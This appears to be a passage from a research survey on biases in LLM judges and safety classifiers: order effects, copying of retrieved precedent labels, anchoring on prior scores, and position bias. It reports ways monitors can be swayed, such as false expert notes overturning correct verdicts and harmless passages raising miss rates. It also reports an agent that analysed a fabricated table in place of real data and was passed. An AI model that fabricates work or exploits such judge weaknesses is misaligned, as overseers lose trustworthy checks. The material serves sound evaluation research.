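Earlier scores can also pull later ones toward them. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators (2024)* examined judges that rated several qualities of the same summary, such as coherence, in one prompt. When the previous score was above 5 out of 10, the next score was much higher on average than when it was 5 or below. Some of this difference is justified, because a good summary tends to be good in several ways, but the link was strong enough to make the scores less accurate.

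The simplified judge from the discussion of demonstrations can show how one mechanism produces both results. Suppose that the judge reads a history in two ways. It continues the pattern of earlier verdicts, and it also uses the earlier comments as a standard for the new one:

log-odds of a flag = s + g + a·v − k·h

As before, s is the judge's leaning in a fresh context, and g is the effect of having any history at all. The average earlier verdict, v, runs from −1 when the judge passed everything to +1 when it flagged everything, and h measures how harmful the earlier comments really were on the same scale. The copying has strength a and the comparison has strength k. When the earlier verdicts are all correct, v equals h and the history contributes g + (a − k)v. The judge shows assimilation if a is larger than k, and contrast if k is larger.

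Suppose s = 0 for a borderline comment such as the one about the referee, and g = −0.4, a = 0.5 and k = 0.8. The judge then flags the comment 33% of the time after a run of real threats that it correctly flagged, and 48% of the time after a run of harmless comments that it correctly passed. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern in Temkit's averages, where the judge is more lenient after either history than in a fresh context, and most lenient after a run of violations. The judge in this example still copies its earlier verdicts, but the comparison with real threats outweighs the copying.

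Now suppose the judge wrongly flagged a run of harmless jokes. The earlier verdicts are harsh and the earlier comments are mild, so copying and comparison both push toward a flag, and the judge flags the referee comment 71% of the time. If real judges work at all like this, correct histories affect the next verdict least. Temkit used only correct histories and notes that mistaken ones might have a different effect.

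Real judges do not follow the formula exactly. When Xie and Alanwar replaced both the texts and the verdicts, fewer decisions changed than the combined total from replacing each separately. Verdicts that did not match the texts often made the model less certain instead of pushing it toward a particular decision.

Being drawn to the recent past can be useful when the evidence is poor. People who judge the tilt of a pattern on a screen are pulled toward the tilt of the previous ones. In *Serial Dependence Emerges from Optimizing Vision for Noise Robustness (2026)*, an artificial vision model developed the same attraction when researchers trained it on noisy images. More noise in training produced a stronger pull, and a model trained without noise showed none. What a person sees now usually resembles what they saw a moment ago, so the past helps to fill in a blurred image. By the same reasoning,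 a judge would lean on earlier verdicts mostly for unclear comments, which may help in a heated thread but would not help with a shuffled batch of unrelated posts.

The most detailed look at the copying itself comes from Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, who studied 22 open models with up to 73 billion parameters. Each model answered two different yes-or-no questions about the same thing, for example whether chess is a sport and then whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong fixed the first answer as "yes" or "no", so that the two conversations differed in exactly one token, and measured the effect on the second:

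coupling = log-odds("yes" | first answer "yes") − log-odds("yes" | first answer "no")

The coupling was positive (assimilation) for some pairs of questions and negative (contrast) for others. Inside each model, the first answer left a trace along a single direction, which is a particular pattern in the numbers that the network passes from layer to layer. When Armstrong removed that pattern, at most 17% of the coupling remained in any model.

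The trace was consistent within a model, but its effect on later answers varied. Strengthening it pushed the second answer the opposite way for up to 21% of questions in three models trained only to predict text, and for 14% to 49% in versions of the same models further trained to follow instructions. In a later release of one of them, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the figure was 96%. Changing only the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the conversation) could also reverse how that model used the trace.

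The experiment used questions about a single subject rather than verdicts on a series of comments, and the answer to one question sometimes bears on the answer to another. It still suggests why studies of different models disagree about the direction of the effect. A judge can retain its earlier answer in much the same form and then either follow it or react against it, depending on how its developer trained it and how the operator worded the instructions. The football club could therefore measure contrast in its judge one month, but the judge could show assimilation the next month if the club updates the model or rewrites the system prompt.

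## Do retrieved past cases and earlier scores sway the decision?

Starting a new conversation for every item removes the judge's session history, but many systems then deliberately add past cases found by a search program, or the score from an earlier check, to the prompt. Yao and colleagues found that changing the decisions recorded on three precedents from denial to approval raised one model's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. The largest models they tested did not follow the recorded decisions, but the facts of the precedents still shifted their decisions in the opposite direction.

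Those experiments concern refunds, warranties and claims. The evidence from safety work is more limited. It comes from two moderation systems built around retrieved cases, a test of safety classifiers that read harmless documents alongside the item being classified, and a test on messages from a compliance system.

### Three near-copies of one request

Yao and colleagues paraphrased nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund rules and Apple's warranty, into five or six numbered criteria each. From 310 invented requests, they kept 65 that looked like close calls for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. For each request, they wrote six near-copies that changed one to five details. Under the policy, three of these should be approved and three should be denied. Three annotators who saw only the policy agreed with the intended answer on all 70 copies they checked. The model then decided the original request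 with three of its near-copies beside it as precedents, with or without recorded decisions (labels).

In one case, a guest asked for a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that do not function but excludes minor inconveniences, and DeepSeek granted the refund in three of six runs without precedents. The three altered copies of the case that deserved denial, used as precedents, described a shower head that sprayed to one side, guests who had left the hot tap running for an hour, and a complaint made three weeks after checkout with no evidence. DeepSeek's decision on the original case matched the labels on these precedents in every run, and it granted the refund every time when they had no labels.

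The copies that deserved approval described much worse problems: a host who cancelled the day before, a winter stay with no hot water, and a flat with no running water. When these were shown beside the request without labels, DeepSeek refused the request in all six runs and called the ten-minute supply "a minor inconvenience".

Yao and colleagues measure the two influences separately:

L = approval rate with approval labels − approval rate with denial labels, averaged over both sets of facts

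F = approval rate beside unlabelled cases that deserve approval − approval rate beside unlabelled cases that deserve denial

L is the label effect and F is the facts contrast. Across all 65 requests, DeepSeek approved 51.5% of the time without precedents. With them, its approval rates were:

| Labels on the three precedents | Facts deserve approval | Facts deserve denial |
|---|---|---|
| All approvals | 40.0% | 76.7% |
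| None | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| All denials | 6.4% | 32.1% |

The labels made a difference of 33.6 points in one column and 44.6 in the other, an average of 39.1. The facts contrast, from the middle row, is about −24 points.

When the labels are correct, these two influences largely cancel. DeepSeek approved 40.0% of requests when shown correctly approved cases and 32.1% when shown correctly denied ones, a gap of 8 points. When the labels are wrong, the influences add up. DeepSeek then approved 76.7% of requests when shown wrongly approved cases and 6.4% when shown wrongly denied ones, a gap of 70 points. The simplified judge that copies earlier verdicts while comparing the new item with earlier ones behaves the same way. An operator who tested only with correct decisions might therefore conclude that precedents hardly matter, and discover their effect only after a batch of decisions is recorded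 wrongly.

The label effect was positive under all nine policies. It rose to 51.9 points when the copies differed from the request only on the criterion that made it a close call. The effect was at least as large on the 41 requests that more runs showed were not close calls (41.5 points) as on the 24 that were (35.1 points), so labels can sway a judge even when it does not otherwise waver on a request. In a separate test with fictional policies, letting DeepSeek reason before answering cut the effect from 55.1 points to 37.5. Telling it not to rely on past decisions also reduced the effect but did not remove it.

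### Which models follow the labels

Six Claude and GPT models decided the same requests. The first figure in each cell comes from the original near-copies, and the second from the copies that differ only on the deciding criterion.

| Model | Label effect (points) | Facts contrast (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 / +31.3 | −22.1 / −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 / +23.1 | −27.2 / −31.3 |
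| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 / −3.6 | −19.0 / −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 / +36.4 | −19.5 / −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 / +2.3 | −12.8 / −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 / −7.9 | −27.2 / −41.0 |

The smallest model in each family followed the labels, but the largest did not. Sol moved significantly away from them in one of its two tests. Opus's average shift was near zero, although its decisions on individual requests shifted in opposite directions. The facts contrast was negative in all twelve tests, by 13 to 41 points, with the largest differences for Opus and Sol. Size may not explain the difference in label-following, because the small and large models in each family also differ in other ways.

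All 65 requests were close calls for DeepSeek but not necessarily for the other models, whose figures might differ on requests chosen to be hard for them. The requests seem to have been easy for Sol, which matched the annotators' answer 94.9% of the time without precedents and less often after reading unlabelled cases of either kind.

### A missing feature or a higher bar

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the facts contrast. The first is that the model infers from a strong case what the new one lacks. After a case about a flat with no hot water at all, it treats this guest's ten minutes of hot water as a reason to refuse, whether or not the policy makes it one. The second is that the strong case raises the standard for a serious complaint. The model still identifies the same facts in the request, but now rates ten minutes of hot water as a small complaint. The second explanation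 resembles threshold priming, in which excellent documents lower the scores of those that follow.

What an operator should do depends on how the precedents affect the model's decision. If the model is drawing a sound inference from them, the precedents are working as intended. But if its standard shifts depending on which cases the search program finds, two guests with the same complaint could get different answers.

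To tell the two explanations apart, Yao and colleagues split the requests by the annotators' answer. An inference that followed the policy should mostly lead the model to turn down more requests that deserved denial, while a higher bar should also lead it to turn down more that deserved approval. DeepSeek's facts contrast was −24.6 points on requests that the annotators would approve and −25.0 on those they would deny. This similarity counts against an inference that purely followed the policy. But a model that inferred too much from missing features the policy does not require would also turn down deserving requests, so the result fits both explanations. The estimates are also rough, with margins of more than 15 points either way.

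### Copying from a near-identical case

Labels mattered far less when the precedents did not closely resemble the request. In another test, Yao and colleagues gave DeepSeek the near-copies of a different request under the same policy. The label effect fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, and the remaining effect could be chance. The facts contrast shrank less, from −30.3 to −16.7.

Research on older models found the same dependence on resemblance. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that models could keep up to 95% of the benefit of worked examples when the prompt gave only the example texts or only the possible labels. The examples mostly helped the models recognize the task, so it mattered little which label went with which text. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) found that the pairing does matter when an example closely resembles the new item. They had two small models,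 GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, classify product reviews, with an identical copy of the review among the examples. When the copy had the wrong label, GPT-J repeated that label 73.9% of the time and GPT-NeoX 81.7%. With ordinary, correctly labelled examples, GPT-J misclassified about 16% of these reviews.

Lyu and colleagues call this the copying effect. Repetition strengthens it. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), models did not always repeat the label when the prompt contained one exact copy of the input, but they always did when it contained four. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports that the tendency to copy labels faded during training when the prompts contained random or contrasting examples.

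The residents who had just read about inflammatory bowel disease made a similar mistake with the coeliac case, carrying over a diagnosis that was right for another patient. DeepSeek was also swayed by labels that were right for their own cases. Adding correct denial labels to the copies that deserved denial cut its approval rate from 58.5% to 32.1%, even though the request lacked the details that justified those denials. Unlike the residents, who had to compare the two cases from memory, DeepSeek had both cases and the written rules in its input.

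### When a search program picks the cases

In practice a search program chooses the precedents, so Yao and colleagues put all 780 near-copies in a store and had a keyword search return three for each request. For 61 of the 65 requests, all three were near-copies of that request. Switching all the retrieved labels from denial to approval raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 71.0 points. Reversing every label in the store moved its decisions 24.9 points toward the wrong labels. This effect is probably smaller because the search often returns a mixture of approvals and denials, and reversing a mixture still leaves some of each. When the store held no copies of the request, reversing the labels still moved decisions by 15.6 points.

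Opus and Sol showed no detectable shift toward the reversed labels, but precedents with correct labels lowered their agreement with the annotators by 19.7 and 15.4 points, respectively, compared with having no precedents. Reversing the labels raised Opus's agreement by 12 points. Correcting the records would therefore help an operator who uses DeepSeek but would not fix the problem with Opus, which seems to come from the cases themselves. The policy does not directly settle the answer for most of these requests, so disagreeing with the annotators is not always a mistake. The store also held only cases written for the study, and real records may be messier and less alike.

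Some moderation systems are designed to copy from retrieved examples. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety classifier from Meta that retrieves the two most similar safe prompts and the two most similar unsafe ones for each new prompt. Moderators can change the classifier's verdicts within hours by adding examples, without retraining it. On one unfamiliar set of prompts, adding examples from the same source raised its score from 0.229 to 0.791, where 1 is perfect.

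The researchers then reversed every label in the library. The classifier called 99.49% of the safe prompts unsafe, but only 12.29% of the unsafe prompts safe. It had linked each label to the text beside it and was not just following the majority, since each prompt still came with two examples of each label. The researchers attribute the difference between the two error rates to the safety training of the underlying model, Llama 3, which had already learned to recognise harmful content. A library full of wrong labels would therefore cause far more false alarms than misses in this system.

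Most of the 13 safety judges that Alloula and colleagues tested hardly reacted to swapped labels. Those judges were given a few fixed examples, while Class-RAG retrieves the closest matches for each case, and its developers trained it to use them. Either difference could explain why Class-RAG copies labels more. Adding retrieval to an ordinary safety judge changes only how the examples are chosen, and the evidence does not show how much that alone would increase copying.

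In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) go further and use only the labels of past cases to make the final decision. Their system, CaseLaw, moderates posts that stir up hostility between men and women on the Chinese platform RedNote. A language model condenses each post, and the system then takes a vote among the labels of the 16 most similar past cases. Only cases that are similar enough to the post count, and a human decides if there are none. The order of the past cases can't affect the result because the system only counts votes. After a policy change that relabelled a fifth of the posts, CaseLaw found on average 83% of the posts in each risk class, against 66% for a version of Class-RAG.

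Wrong labels on the retrieved cases directly affect such a vote. The researchers warn that many near-identical cases can repeat the same labelling error and outweigh the rest, so they advise operators to keep the stored cases distinct. They also found that the same post can retrieve different precedents on different runs. When GPT-6.1 Sol condensed the posts, the five closest cases changed at least once in five runs for 11.6% of safe posts and 7.6% of violating ones. With the purpose-built model that CaseLaw uses for this step, the five cases were the same every time.

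### Harmless text beside a harmful request

Retrieved text can change a safety verdict even if it contains no past decision. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five safety classifiers on 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five Wikipedia passages that a keyword search had matched to the request. The passages were harmless, but they changed the verdict for 10.9% of requests on average, with rates from 3% to 24% depending on the classifier. When the same models judged a chatbot's answers instead, 8.4% of verdicts changed.

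All the requests were harmful, so any change from "unsafe" to "safe" was a mistake. Of the changed verdicts, 72% went in that direction, whereas random noise would have split them roughly evenly. The average miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. One passage had nearly as much effect as ten, and randomly chosen passages also changed verdicts, so neither the amount of text nor its relevance explains most of the effect.

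The classifiers caught fewer harmful requests when innocent text appeared beside them. This is the opposite of the contrast effect seen with the facts of refund cases, which would have made the requests look worse and led the classifiers to catch more. However, the innocent passages were in the same message as the request, not presented as separate cases for comparison, so the classifiers may have judged the whole message. A moderator who adds background articles to help a judge understand a post could make the judge more lenient in the same way.

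### Scores the item has already received

Besides precedents from similar items, a system can show the judge an earlier verdict on the same item, such as a small classifier's score of 2 out of 3 for the referee comment. Psychologists call the influence of a previously seen number "anchoring". Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges for it in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. The judges scored 20 fixed texts (summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers) from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 counted as acceptance.

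The researchers gave each judge every text in three versions of the prompt. The first contained only the text and the criteria, the second added that the text was a revision, and the third also included an attempt number and a prior score. They drew that score at random between 0 and 3.99, regardless of the text, and did not tell the judges this. They made 192,000 calls in all, 100 for each combination of judge, text, prompt and temperature.

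Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores with the third version than with the first. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's barely moved. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. Judgments of code reviews changed least. All eight judges are older than the models in Yao and colleagues' test.

It is less clear that the prior score itself lowered the new scores. The third version also contained an attempt number, and no judge ever saw a high prior score, so the experiment cannot separate judges moving toward the prior score from judges being harsher on any text that had failed before. In a closer look at one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 lowered its score by about as much after a prior score of 3.9 as after 1.0. A judge using the prior score as evidence should have reacted more strongly to the 1.0.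 On one summary, however, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score.

A second experiment, with GPT-4.1, gives clearer evidence and is closer to moderation. It used 441 messages from a compliance system for marketing campaigns. Humans had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an earlier classifier had got 222 of them wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it saw only the message and 11.3% when it also saw the classifier's wrong label. Telling the model only that the message was a revision made almost no difference.

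For the 219 messages that the classifier had labeled correctly, the researchers put a made-up wrong label in the prompt. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and its agreement with the made-up label rose by almost as much. With three possible labels, a judge that had merely become less accurate would have spread its new errors over both wrong answers, so the label in the prompt probably caused the drop. A platform that uses a second judge to catch the first one's mistakes would lose about half of the corrections if it showed the second judge the first verdict.

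### A false note to a judge that can check

A judge with tools could in principle ignore an earlier verdict and check the agent's work itself. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four such judges on about 980 records of AI agents working on databases, files, web searches and software. The judges could inspect the results, and for most tasks they could also run code or query the database. They had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, which is close to a safety monitor's work, though they judged success rather than harm. Automatic checks determined the correct answers.

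Each judge first assessed every record three times, and the researchers used the majority verdict. They then repeated the three assessments with a note added to the judge's instructions. The note said that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The verdict in the note was therefore correct only when the judge's had been wrong.

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Right verdicts overturned by a false note | Wrong verdicts corrected by a true note |
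|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 38% | 65% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71% | 28% | 42% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 24% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 11% | 33% |

Opus was the most accurate judge without the note and lost more correct verdicts than any other judge with it. Sonnet's figure may be low because it favoured its own work, since it had acted as the agent in the two software test sets, which supplied most of the records. On the other three sets, false notes overturned 21% of its correct verdicts. Some of the changes in the table are noise, because rerunning the judges without the note would also have changed some verdicts.

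Some deference is reasonable. Suppose a judge is right three times in four and an expert nine times in ten, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the expert is right 75% of the time. The judges had no reason to think the note was false, and all four changed their wrong verdicts more readily than their right ones, so the evidence still influenced them. But the argument for deferring holds only while the judge is unsure. In one run, the judge counted all 200 customer records that an agent had been told to move, found them correct, and failed the agent anyway, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." Unlike the judges that never mentioned misleading date labels, this one stated what had changed its verdict.

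Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, compare the runs with and without the note. The panel classed 67% to 75% of the two Claude models' harmful changes as over-trust, meaning the judge investigated as before, reached the right conclusion and then reversed it. The other two judges more often invented evidence or stopped investigating too early. Both Claude judges were also more likely to give in to the note when they had investigated longer. This may be because harder cases need more investigation, but it gives an operator little reason to expect longer checks to solve the problem.

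The note's effect depended heavily on its wording and apparent source. In a separate test on failed tasks, Brown and colleagues told Sonnet that the agent had made certain types of error and counted how many more of them Sonnet then reported. Sonnet reported 80% of the types it had not found by itself when the claim was attributed to a domain expert, and 38% when it was attributed to an earlier LLM judge. Asking Sonnet to check for the errors had a much smaller effect than stating that they were there. A claim at the end of the record had more effect in a user message (66%) than in the judge's own voice (43%), so a late position alone does not explain the influence.

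On four of the five sets of tasks, false claims of failure, which can cause good work to be rejected, overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success, which can let bad work through. But on the largest set, software repairs, false claims of success overturned 36% of correct verdicts, compared with 21% for false claims of failure.

One database task shows how a claim of success can lead a judge to miss a serious fault. An agent was supposed to analyse the records of about 300,000 employees, but it made up a table of 12 and analysed that instead. When the judge was given a note saying that the work was finished, it saw the real tables listed but never opened them, and rated the work 95% complete. Without the note, it queried the real tables, discovered the substitution and rated the work 25% complete.

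## Does the order of the material under judgment matter?

A judge can change its verdict when the parts of an item are reordered, even in a fresh context. The direction of the effect depends on the task. GPT models that rate a defendant's guilt give extra weight to the evidence they read last, while models that look for the majority among 2,000 items do best when the majority comes first. The research on safety judgments consists of one study of paired answers, one study of answer options, and tests of monitors on long transcripts. The rest of the research covers chatbot answers, news summaries, criminal cases and simple classification tasks.

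### Two answers, two orders

When a judge compares two answers, swapping them should not change which one wins. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues generated two similar answers to each of 80 questions and had three judges compare every pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. Claude-v1's inconsistency came partly from the labels "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". When the researchers changed them, its consistency rose to 56%, and its remaining bias favoured the second answer.

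Two measures describe this behaviour. Let f be the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first answer in both orders, and r the share on which it picks the second answer in both orders. Leaving ties aside:

flip rate = f + r

position bias = |Pr(first answer wins) − ½| = |f − r| / 2

A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would have a flip rate of 50% but no position bias. A judge with a position bias of 0.19 must flip on at least 38% of pairs.

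Newer judges differ widely on the second measure. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on chatbot answers and found a position bias of 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125, so even models from the same family can differ widely. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves on reruns, so an operator who only reran the same prompt would have missed their bias.

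In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected over 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges and found that position bias depended strongly on the quality gap between the answers and only weakly on the length of the texts. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which used texts that people had already ranked, also found the bias mostly in pairs of similar quality.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs that were nearly all closely matched. Four judges compared AI-written summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. Judges had picked the longer summary 74% of the time when lengths varied, so the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length. With lengths controlled and no option to call a tie, between 24% and 53% of verdicts flipped when the summaries swapped places.

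DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest rate of changing its choice when the summaries were swapped, which occurred when the article came before them. Choosing at random would have produced changes almost as often, but DeepSeek picked the first summary in both orders 52 times as often as it picked the second in both. When the article came after the summaries, DeepSeek favoured the second one. Judges preferred the summary next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, including both of DeepSeek's. Only GPT-4o mini favoured the second summary in both layouts, as a judge would if it simply gave more weight to whatever it had read last.

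Pairs whose verdicts flipped were barely more similar than the rest (0.876 against 0.868 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning). Zarei and colleagues conclude that a judge falls back on position when it has to choose but can't find a clear difference in quality. That fits the results on close pairs, because nearly every pair in their set was close. But position may do more than break ties. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) reports that the bias can shift from the first option to the last as the quality of the options changes, and that models tend to prefer the middle option when there are three.

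Later models do not always share the preference for the first answer that Zheng and colleagues found. *BayesJudge* (2026) had judges compare summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 pairs, and whichever came first for only one. GPT-4o mini also strongly favored the second position (273 pairs against 27), and DeepSeek-V4-Flash favored it by a smaller margin. Yet Norman and colleagues measured a position bias of only 0.041 for the same Haiku model on chatbot answers. The bias seems to depend on the combination of judge, task and prompt, so an operator can't infer it from the model alone.

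### Which answer is safer?

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant measured position bias on safety itself. Their 11 judges compared 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexual content and child sexual abuse material, and said which answer was safer. In one test the two answers were identical, so the right verdict was a tie. In the other they came from two different models, and the researchers measured how much a model's win rate changed when its answers moved to the other position. Positive numbers mean that the judge favoured the first position:

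| Judge | Identical answers | Answers from two models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +64 | +4 |
| Llama 3 70B | +9 | +18 |
| Command R | −36 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | −15 |
| GPT-4o mini | +1 | −23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −11 | −29 |

Seven of the 11 judges shifted by more than 10 points when the answers came from different models, five toward the second position and two toward the first. Rerunning the same prompts moved win rates by less than one point, so noise can't explain these shifts. If a researcher always put a new model's answers second and used Claude 3 Haiku as the judge, the new model could look much safer than if its answers came first.

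The results in the two columns also differ. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini almost always recognised identical answers as a tie but showed bias on different ones. Llama 3 8B failed badly on identical answers but was fairly steady on different ones. Finding out how a judge behaves on real comparisons therefore requires testing it on them. All of these judges are several generations old, and nobody has published the same test for the models that now do most safety grading.

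### Which option comes first

A judge that assesses one comment at a time has no second answer to swap, but its prompt may still list the possible verdicts. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven safety test sets of about 200 items each and asked models to choose between (A) flagging the content and (B) not flagging it. For four models and three of the test sets, Hu then swapped the letters and, separately, reworded the instructions without changing the letters.

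XSTest contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, alongside requests that really are harmful. Ethics contains descriptions of moral and immoral actions, and WildGuard contains ordinary and adversarial prompts. Each cell below gives the false-alarm rate, then the miss rate:

| Model and test set | Original prompt | Letters exchanged | Instructions reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, XSTest | 97% / 0% | 33% / 3% | 49% / 1% |
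| Llama 3.1 8B, WildGuard | 68% / 21% | 36% / 12% | 45% / 24% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Ethics | 26% / 6% | 4% / 46% | 30% / 6% |
| OLMo 2 7B, Ethics | 3% / 80% | 73% / 2% | 6% / 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, WildGuard | 12% / 27% | 6% / 33% | 13% / 30% |

Swapping the two option letters cut Llama's false alarm rate on XSTest from 97% to 33%. Option order can't be credited with the whole drop, because rewording the instructions also cut the rate, to 49%. Llama's tendency to flag nearly everything was fragile, and almost any change to the prompt might have weakened it.

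Gemma and OLMo give clearer evidence. Rewording barely affected Gemma's verdicts on Ethics, but exchanging the letters took it from making mostly false alarms to missing almost half of the immoral actions. OLMo changed in the opposite direction, from missing 80% of the immoral actions to flagging 73% of the harmless ones. In signal detection terms, both changes were mainly threshold shifts. OLMo's c fell from about 1.4 to −1.3 while its d′ rose only from 1.0 to 1.4, so it could tell the two kinds of action apart about as well as before. Llama's results on WildGuard were different, since both error rates fell and d′ rose from 0.3 to 1.5.

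Hu's test can't distinguish a preference for a letter from a preference for a place in the list. The models are also small and come from 2024, and Hu did not swap the letters when testing the newer commercial models in the same benchmark. Qwen's errors kept the same direction on all three test sets, so even small models don't necessarily have the problem. Alloula and colleagues found that judges followed a new policy more readily when the labels were "A" and "B" than when they were "safe" and "unsafe", which is a practical reason to use letters. But a developer who does so may get a judge that is also affected by the order of the options.

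### Incriminating evidence first or last

Evidence for and against a verdict also has to appear in some order. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on six simplified Polish criminal cases that an earlier study had given to judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people. Every case had one passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence. The models read them in either order and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In half of the trials they also gave a rating halfway, after the first passage. Each model judged 720 trials, about as many as the people had. The average final ratings were:

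| | One rating, guilt evidence first | One rating, guilt evidence last | Extra rating halfway, guilt evidence first | Extra rating halfway, guilt evidence last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 4.00 | 5.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 4.24 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 4.75 | 5.35 |

People and both models gave higher ratings when the incriminating passage came last, which is a recency effect. With a single rating, the effect was 0.8 points for people, 1.2 for GPT-4o and 0.2 for GPT-5.2. The program drew cases at random, and they differed greatly in how guilty the defendants looked, so the raw averages are slightly uneven. The effect remained significant in both models after Bessis and colleagues adjusted for the differences between cases.

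The halfway rating made the order matter more for all three. The gap grew to about 1.8 points for people and for GPT-4o, and to 0.6 for GPT-5.2. Giving a halfway rating also raised GPT-4o's final ratings in both orders, but not people's. The model's first rating stayed in the conversation, so this may be another case of an earlier verdict changing the next one. But a second question of any kind might have had the same effect, and Bessis and colleagues did not include an unrelated halfway question to distinguish the two explanations.

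Reversing the passages also changes each one's position in the prompt, so the legal study can't separate the effect of order from that of position. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) comes closer by putting one piece of evidence in four different positions among ten, with the same neutral filler in the other nine. The models' stated belief still depended on the position. The effect was largest in the classifier that gave the most accurate probabilities of all the models on the paper's main test, so good accuracy doesn't guarantee that a judge ignores order.

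Early evidence can also have the advantage. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models equal numbers of documents for and against something they already believed. The models kept the belief more often when the supporting documents came first. The prior belief may explain why this result differs from the criminal cases, where the models had no view about the defendant before reading the file.

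The timing of the question affects position bias in people, because someone who revises an opinion as the evidence arrives may weigh it differently from someone who forms one at the end. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths found that it biases language models in the opposite direction (*Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*), and that newer models have stronger position biases than older ones. In the legal study, by contrast, asking for a rating halfway through increased recency in both people and models, and the newer GPT model had the smaller bias. Two models and six cases are too few to settle the question, but the disagreement is a reason not to assume that the next model will be less sensitive to order, or that findings about jurors will apply to it.

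For the football club, a recency effect would make the verdict on the referee comment depend on whether the forum program exports the thread oldest or newest first. The ratings in the legal study suggest that the shift would usually be modest with a newer model, but this comment is borderline, so even a small shift could change the verdict.

### Two thousand items and one answer

Sometimes an operator wants a single answer about a large collection, such as whether most of a thread is abusive and the club should lock it. The judge then has to reach one verdict on all the comments together, whereas in the batches that Xie and Alanwar studied, it wrote a verdict on each comment.

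Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, gave 15 models sets of 2,000 short items and asked which of two labels was more common. The five labeling tasks were easy, such as deciding whether a review was positive or whether an answer to a sum was odd. They kept only items that two reference models had classified correctly when shown them one at a time. In each set, 1,100 items had the majority label and 900 had the minority label. A model that classified each item independently with 90% accuracy would pick the wrong majority label about once in a billion attempts.

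The models did far worse than that, and their accuracy depended on the arrangement. The researchers tried seven arrangements, including a random shuffle and ones with the majority in a single block at the start, middle or end. The gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst arrangements was always at least 40 percentage points. It was 40 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 91 for Gemma 4 26B. Two models ran out of room for their answers in roughly nine runs out of ten, so their figures mean little. Comparing the best and worst of seven arrangements also exaggerates any gap. With 30 runs per arrangement, a model that was right 70% of the time regardless of order would show a gap of roughly 20 points by chance. The measured gaps are larger and follow a pattern. Models were generally most accurate with the majority at the start, and more than half did worst with it in the middle.

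The reasoning that some models wrote before answering suggests why. Chen and colleagues read the reasoning behind 222 wrong answers and found that in 72% of them the model mainly discussed consecutive items from the beginning, typically stopping within the first 200. If the 900 minority items come first, a model that stops there has covered only minority items. Across four models, the reasoning named fewer than a quarter of the items in 671 runs, and about 70% of those answers were right. It named every item in only 30 runs, of which 29 had the right answer. The difference is large, although written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model computes, and the models may have finished the list mainly on easier tasks.

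The order effect was still visible with 100 items. It generally grew as the number of items increased or the labels became more evenly split. The reasoning covered nearly the whole list at 100 or 200 items, but less than a fifth of it at 2,000. Incomplete coverage therefore probably explains much of the effect in long lists but less of it in short ones.

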